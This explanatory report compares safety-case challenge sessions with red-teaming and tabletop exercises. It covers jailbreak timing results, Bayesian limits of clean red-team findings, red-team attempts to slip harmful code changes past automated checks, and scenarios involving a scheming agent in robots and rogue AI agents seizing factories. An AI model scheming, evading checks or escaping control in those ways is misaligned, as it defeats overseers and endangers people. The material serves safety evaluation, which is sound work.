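People can easily mistake a session that produces no serious defeater for evidence that the system is safe. AISI's caution about failed searches for flaws applies here, and a rough calculation indicates how much it matters.

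Suppose a safety case has 20 load-bearing claims and one of them contains a serious flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of the 20. The three scenarios in a half-day session touch six claims. Challengers who never miss a flaw in a claim they examine would find this one 30% of the time. If they miss half of such flaws, they would find it only 15% of the time:

6/20 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The flawed case would therefore come through without a serious defeater 85% of the time. If a sound case always does so, someone who began with even odds that the case was sound should end up only slightly more confident:

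1 / (1 + 0.85) ≈ 0.54.

The numbers are invented, and a good organiser would choose the six claims that seem weakest, which should improve the odds. But a short session that finds nothing will usually be weak evidence, even with capable challengers.

It is less clear how to treat a session that finds defeaters which the case authors then refute. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should only restore the earlier level of confidence or raise it further. An increase seems justified when the case authors had to produce new evidence that could have gone against them, such as the result of an unannounced drill. If they only explained a badly worded claim, neither the system's safety nor the evidence for it has improved.

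The organiser can reduce the risk of false reassurance by keeping the word "passed" out of the record, which could instead read: "Four challengers tested version 7 with three scenarios, which touched 6 of the 20 load-bearing claims. Two defeaters remain open." The formal reviewers would then know that nobody had tested the other 14 claims.

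## How challenge sessions compare with red-teaming and tabletop exercises

Some defeaters that a challenge session leaves open need to be tested rather than discussed further. If the challengers doubt that a safeguard would withstand a determined attacker, a red team needs to attack it. If they doubt that managers would switch the system off in time, the developer can put them through an imagined crisis in a tabletop exercise. Both methods are better established than challenge sessions, so a developer that already uses them may wonder what a session would add.

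### What each method tests

Barrett and colleagues use "red-teaming" for sessions in which a team attacks its own safety argument, but AI developers usually use it for attacks on the AI system itself. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated attacks have blurred the line between this second kind of red-teaming and safety benchmarks, which test a model with a standard set of prompts.

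*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red teaming through cybersecurity to military war games. It criticises AI red teams for concentrating on technical flaws in models and argues that they should also examine the surrounding networks, data and people. A red team that did this would examine some of the same things as a challenge session, but it would still report what it got the system to do, while a challenge session records which claims in the safety case lack support.

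The table compares the methods in their usual forms, with rough costs.

| | Challenge session | Red-teaming | Tabletop exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | The argument that the system is safe enough | The AI system and its safeguards | The decisions of people and organisations in a crisis |
| What goes in | A fixed version of the safety case, its evidence and a few scenarios | Access to the system, a list of harmful outcomes, and a budget | A crisis that develops in stages, and roles for the players |
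| What comes out | Defeaters attached to particular claims | Successful attacks, or a record of failed ones | Missing plans, unclear responsibilities and unmet needs |
| Who takes part | Authors, independent challengers and the decision-maker | Specialist attackers, often with automated tools | Officials, managers or staff who might face the crisis |
| Cost | Half a day for about six people, plus reading | Hours or more of skilled work, plus computing | One or two hours for 3 to 16 people, plus writing the scenario |
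| What it can't show | Whether the system behaves as the authors expect | Whether the safety argument follows from the results | Whether equipment and procedures work in practice |

### Two recent red-teaming exercises

UK AISI has a red team that simulates attacks on AI models. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article from May. The team shares such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. AISI's biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

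The time an attack takes can be a measurement. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, states that the time experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* limits this finding to the best-protected models and certain kinds of malicious request. Every system AISI tested remained vulnerable.

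A safeguard that delays an expert for six hours may be useful in a safety case, but only if somebody notices the attack and responds within that time. The case would then need evidence about monitoring, and it would have to cover what happens after one expert succeeds and shares the method, since the next attacker may need only minutes.

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes a test of how much it would cost to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers attacked all four under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000. They did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs across the four models differed by more than a factor of a hundred.

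### What it proves when a red team finds nothing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't imply that the risks are low, because red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. The result also depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they play and which tools the model can use. These limits matter if a developer wants to cite the result as evidence of safety.

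*Security practices in AI development* (2025) discusses a harsher criticism by Feffer and colleagues, that red-teaming can become "security theater" because a company can adjust the practice to suit its own idea of safety and mention it whenever the public is worried. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that AI red-teaming lacks a coherent theory, although its main aim seems to be to cover every kind of harm a system could cause. Without a complete list of those harms, nobody can tell how close a red team has come to covering them all.

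Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts much of the criticism but not the conclusion that clean results are close to worthless. How much they prove depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a model produces a harmful output either at an unacceptable rate p or at an acceptable rate half as high. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

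The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. The AdvBench benchmark has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and a p of 1%, the ratio is about 0.07, so someone who began with even odds would put the chance of the unacceptable rate at about 7%. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and that chance falls only to about 44%.

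To cut the odds by a factor of ten, the testers need about 4.6/p prompts without a harmful output. That is about 460 prompts for a 1% rate and 460,000 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. A benchmark result with no harmful outputs can therefore support a claim about common failures but provides almost no evidence about very rare ones.

Kaur also calculates that a clean result at the 1% rate carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. In 520 prompts, testers would expect about five harmful outputs at that rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate, so seeing only one is also evidence for the acceptable rate. But if the safety case claims that the model cannot produce a certain output, one reproducible example refutes that claim.

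The calculation so far assumes a fixed list of prompts, but a skilled red team adapts to the system. Kaur extends the formula to cover this. Suppose a team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine:

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9.

If the team would also break the safe system 85% of the time, perhaps because its scoring counts harmless answers as successes, even five independent failures to break the system would cut the odds by less than one failure did before. A high success rate is therefore a poor reason to trust a red team unless it succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than safe ones.

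These rates are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to find. FAR.AI's design helps a little, because the testers broke two of the four models under the same conditions, so incompetence alone doesn't explain their failure against the other two. But an attacker who can break a weak safeguard may still miss a subtle flaw in a strong one. A developer could learn more by planting a weakness in a copy of its model and giving the red team both that copy and an unaltered one, without saying which is which.

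A safety case's claim should match the test behind it. FAR.AI's result supports a claim that attackers using similar methods and less than $14,000 are unlikely to find a universal jailbreak, but it gives little support to a claim about a government with a hundred times that budget. A challenger who knows the test's budget can ask which attackers the safety case is meant to cover.

### RAND's exercises for European officials

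Tabletop exercises produce evidence about people, or "human data". War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and strategy, describes wargames as a way to study human judgement when real-world data are scarce, as with nuclear war.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, developed jointly by RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second turn added a rival model with equivalent abilities and few safety limits. Its developer had published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone could run a copy.

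Shamir and colleagues announce six recurring issues but list seven:

- when the attacks amount to a national crisis;
- how to deal with a developer that the state has funded and publicly supported;
- how to manage risk when nobody can reliably evaluate the model;
- how to prevent misuse of a model with open weights;
- how to protect critical infrastructure;
- how to use the crisis to improve institutions;
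- how much information to share with allies and possible adversaries.

The officials also identified priorities for preparation, including agreed thresholds for escalation, independent experts who can evaluate AI risks, and a structured way to get information from developers. Without thresholds, they had spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

Some of this bears on the assumptions in a safety case, though none of it tests one. If a developer's emergency plan relies on the government to warn hospitals within a day, the officials' debate is a reason to doubt that it would. The second turn also shows a limit of any plan to take a model offline, since a developer can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. And because the officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, they would have had good reason to ask who had challenged it.

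### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND's American series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations. Girven, one of the researchers, says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of Robot Insurgency, the best documented scenario. Each run took two hours, and players did not need to prepare. They played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee. They first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had begun to take over factories.

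The four runs involved 50 people in total. Some had held very senior posts, but nine of the twelve in the third run were junior analysts. This mix is reasonable for collecting ideas but less so for predicting what a real committee would do.

Notetakers recorded what the players wanted to know and what they wished they had. Smith and colleagues turned these notes into seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks, or response plans. Attribution mattered most, because players who suspected that China was responsible wanted to deter it, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help. In every run, players also questioned whether the United States could carry out a large shutdown of robots and similar machines.

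A wish list can contradict a claim that the items on it already exist, but it isn't evidence that they would work. If a safety case included the claim that the authorities could quickly isolate infected robots, challengers could point out that experienced officials doubted it and ask for evidence.

Other scenarios produced similar findings. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Undefined terms also cause problems in safety cases.

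Smith and colleagues suggest that players in later runs could critique response plans written in advance. That would closely resemble a challenge session, except that the players would be examining a plan rather than an argument backed by evidence.

### A one-hour exercise from Australia

The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (January 2026) describes a 60-minute exercise for ordinary organisations that use AI. It takes three to five people, including a facilitator who needn't be senior or an expert. The three scenarios are a customer chatbot that gives misleading information, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application with inaccurate citations. Participants first see the scenario on the day. They discuss it for 10 minutes, then the facilitator spends half an hour adding "injects", new developments that increase the pressure.

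A group should finish with up to three priority issues and one to three actions it could realistically take in the next few months. The guide doesn't report results from any group that has tried it, so its effect is unknown.

Its best advice for a challenge session is to question vague answers. If someone offers to check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where the organisation has recorded it. These questions would work just as well on a safety case author who says that "the incident team" would handle a breach. Facilitators also have to steer the group away from how the AI works, which is sensible when the players run a small business but would prevent challengers from examining most of the evidence in a frontier AI safety case.

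### What each method would find at RobotCorp

In RobotCorp's challenge session, the group questioned whether a recall would reach the customers whose robots already contain the scheming agent's code. The group didn't examine any robots or contact any customers, so it couldn't tell whether a recall would fail.

A red team would concentrate on how harmful code gets into the robots. Barrett and colleagues list red-teaming among the evidence RobotCorp still has to gather. The attackers try to get harmful changes past the automated checks, learn what the checks rejected, and try again. In another planned test, staff plant harmful behaviour spread over two to five separate changes, then measure how often and how quickly the checks detect it. The red team could also try to make a robot's software exceed a physical limit, which RobotCorp claims is impossible. The red team probably wouldn't discover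 that RobotCorp's customer list is out of date.

A tabletop exercise might reveal that kind of problem. The players might include the head of product development, a lawyer, a customer-service manager and a factory manager from a real customer. In the first turn, an audit finds suspicious code in robots at 40 factories, but nobody knows whether it is dangerous. In the second, a robot injures a worker, and half the factories haven't replied to RobotCorp's warning. The players have to decide who can ask a customer to stop production, who pays for the lost time and what to do if the customer refuses.

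The players in the Robot Insurgency exercises faced a similar problem on a national scale. They wanted to shut down the riskiest machines first, but didn't know which ones were in use or how to coordinate with the manufacturers. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. RobotCorp's players might suggest the same after imagining that 20 factories don't respond.

They might also agree that a recall would take two days, but RobotCorp needs a practice recall to find out how long it would really take. Similarly, staff in the planned suspension drill will record how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, which a discussion is unlikely to reveal.

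### How results pass between the methods

RobotCorp's safety case sets a limit of 1 in 40,000 on the chance of harm through robot code over three months. A red team can't realistically test this figure directly. Even if each trial could represent a whole three-month deployment, the team would need about 184,000 trials without harm, by Kaur's formula, to cut the odds of a 1 in 40,000 rate relative to a 1 in 80,000 rate by a factor of ten.

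The authors can make the problem manageable by dividing a rare accident into more common failures: one checking tool misses the harmful code, a second tool also misses it, and then the physical mechanism fails. If a single tool catches every red-team attempt, it takes only 43 attempts for the odds that its miss rate is 10% rather than 5% to fall by the same factor of ten.

Someone then has to check whether the authors have combined the separate results correctly. RobotCorp's authors assume that their tools miss different things because they chose the tools for their diversity. Barrett and colleagues record a defeater against this assumption. With invented figures, suppose each of two tools misses 10% of harmful changes. If their failures are independent, both will miss

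0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

The challengers ask for evidence that the two tools miss harmful changes independently. There is none, so they ask the red team to test this. The red team submits 200 harmful changes, and 16 of them, or 8%, get past both tools. That is eight times the rate the authors' argument implied, even though each tool may perform exactly as they claimed.

The recorder can now mark the defeater as sustained. RobotCorp could add a tool that works differently. Until it does, the physical mechanisms and the recall have to prevent more of the harm, so the company has a stronger reason to hold the tabletop exercise and the practice recall.

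During the exercise, the factory manager might say that he would never stop a production line because of an email. The authors had assumed that customers would cooperate, so the recorder adds a defeater to the claim about recall. The authors might respond with a contract that lets RobotCorp disable a robot remotely. Remote disabling would give attackers a new way to interfere with the robots, which the red team would also need to test.

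When challengers hand a question to a red team, they should include the exact claim and the result that would refute it. "Find out whether both tools miss more than 2% of harmful changes" gives the red team a clearer target than "Red-team the code checks", and it lets the authors see in advance what a failure would mean.

Emergency plans need the same precision. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers' safety policies focus on preventing failures and neglect how organisations would coordinate after one. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, for which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans. Each plan would state what triggers a response, what the organisation will do and which resources it has set aside. Others could then look for gaps and conflicts between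 the plans.

The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers because these limit managers' discretion. But a developer can use the format without a registry. RobotCorp might write: "If an audit finds harmful code in a shipped version, two named employees telephone every affected customer within four hours." Players in a tabletop exercise can test that commitment by asking what happens when both employees are on holiday.

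### Which should come first

For most safety cases, a challenge session should come before expensive targeted tests, because a half-day session costs little by comparison and may show that a planned test is irrelevant. In Google DeepMind's case, for example, more tests of stealth would not have addressed routes to harm that need little stealth. The RobotCorp team likewise stopped developing a branch of the argument after finding serious defeaters against it.

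Red-teaming should still begin before there is a safety case. Authors need to know something about what the model can do before they can write a credible argument, and developers usually learn this by probing the model during development. If a red team can break an essential safeguard in an afternoon, spending weeks on an argument that relies on that safeguard would be wasteful. A reasonable order is therefore open-ended red-teaming, a first draft of the case, a challenge session, and then targeted red-teaming of the claims the session found weakest.

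The tabletop exercise can usually run alongside the targeted red-teaming because it involves different people. It should come after the challenge session if the challengers are likely to change the emergency plan. A Day After AGI exercise takes 20 to 32 hours of the players' time, not counting the time of the facilitator, briefing expert and notetaker. Finding a date that suits everyone can be harder than getting them to commit the time. RAND scheduled its exercises only when it was confident that at least ten people with varied backgrounds would attend, so a company that wants busy executives or officials to take part should invite them well before the challenge session.

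Sometimes a challenge session should wait. If the safety case relies mainly on a rapid shutdown that nobody has ever practised, the company should hold a drill first. Otherwise the challengers will spend their time debating how long a shutdown takes, which somebody could measure in a day. If a serious attack is already under way, the people responsible have to respond to it first.

Whatever the order, the authors should bring the new results back to the challengers before the formal review. If a red team reports that it found nothing, the authors may write a broader claim than the test supports. The people who run a tabletop exercise may be satisfied with an agreed list of actions that nobody has carried out. In both situations, the challengers can compare the result with the claim that depends on it.

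### When a session adds nothing

Sometimes a developer has test results and a summary that calls the model safe, but no safety case connecting the two. Challengers would have to guess at the argument, so it would be more useful for the authors to write it down, or for the company to run more tests, than to hold a challenge session.

A session is also unnecessary when everyone already agrees on the problem. If the red team has broken a safeguard that the whole case depends on, the engineers should repair it before anyone discusses the rest. If the only open question is a factual one, such as whether a filter runs on contractors' accounts, someone should check the accounts instead of holding a session.

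A challenge session may not be worth the effort for a small safety case either. Suppose a company wants to use a model to sort its internal meeting notes, and the safety case has four claims that a colleague can check in an hour. The Australian exercise, or a careful reading with a checklist, would probably be enough. If the company later lets the model send emails to customers, the old case no longer covers its use, and a session may become worthwhile.

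A challenge session is least useful when it can't change the safety case or the release. The company may have already announced the release date, or the authors may have no time to revise the case before the review. Challengers can still find flaws, and a written record may help the formal reviewers. But if nobody will read the record and nobody has the authority to delay the release, the company can say it held a session but gains little else.
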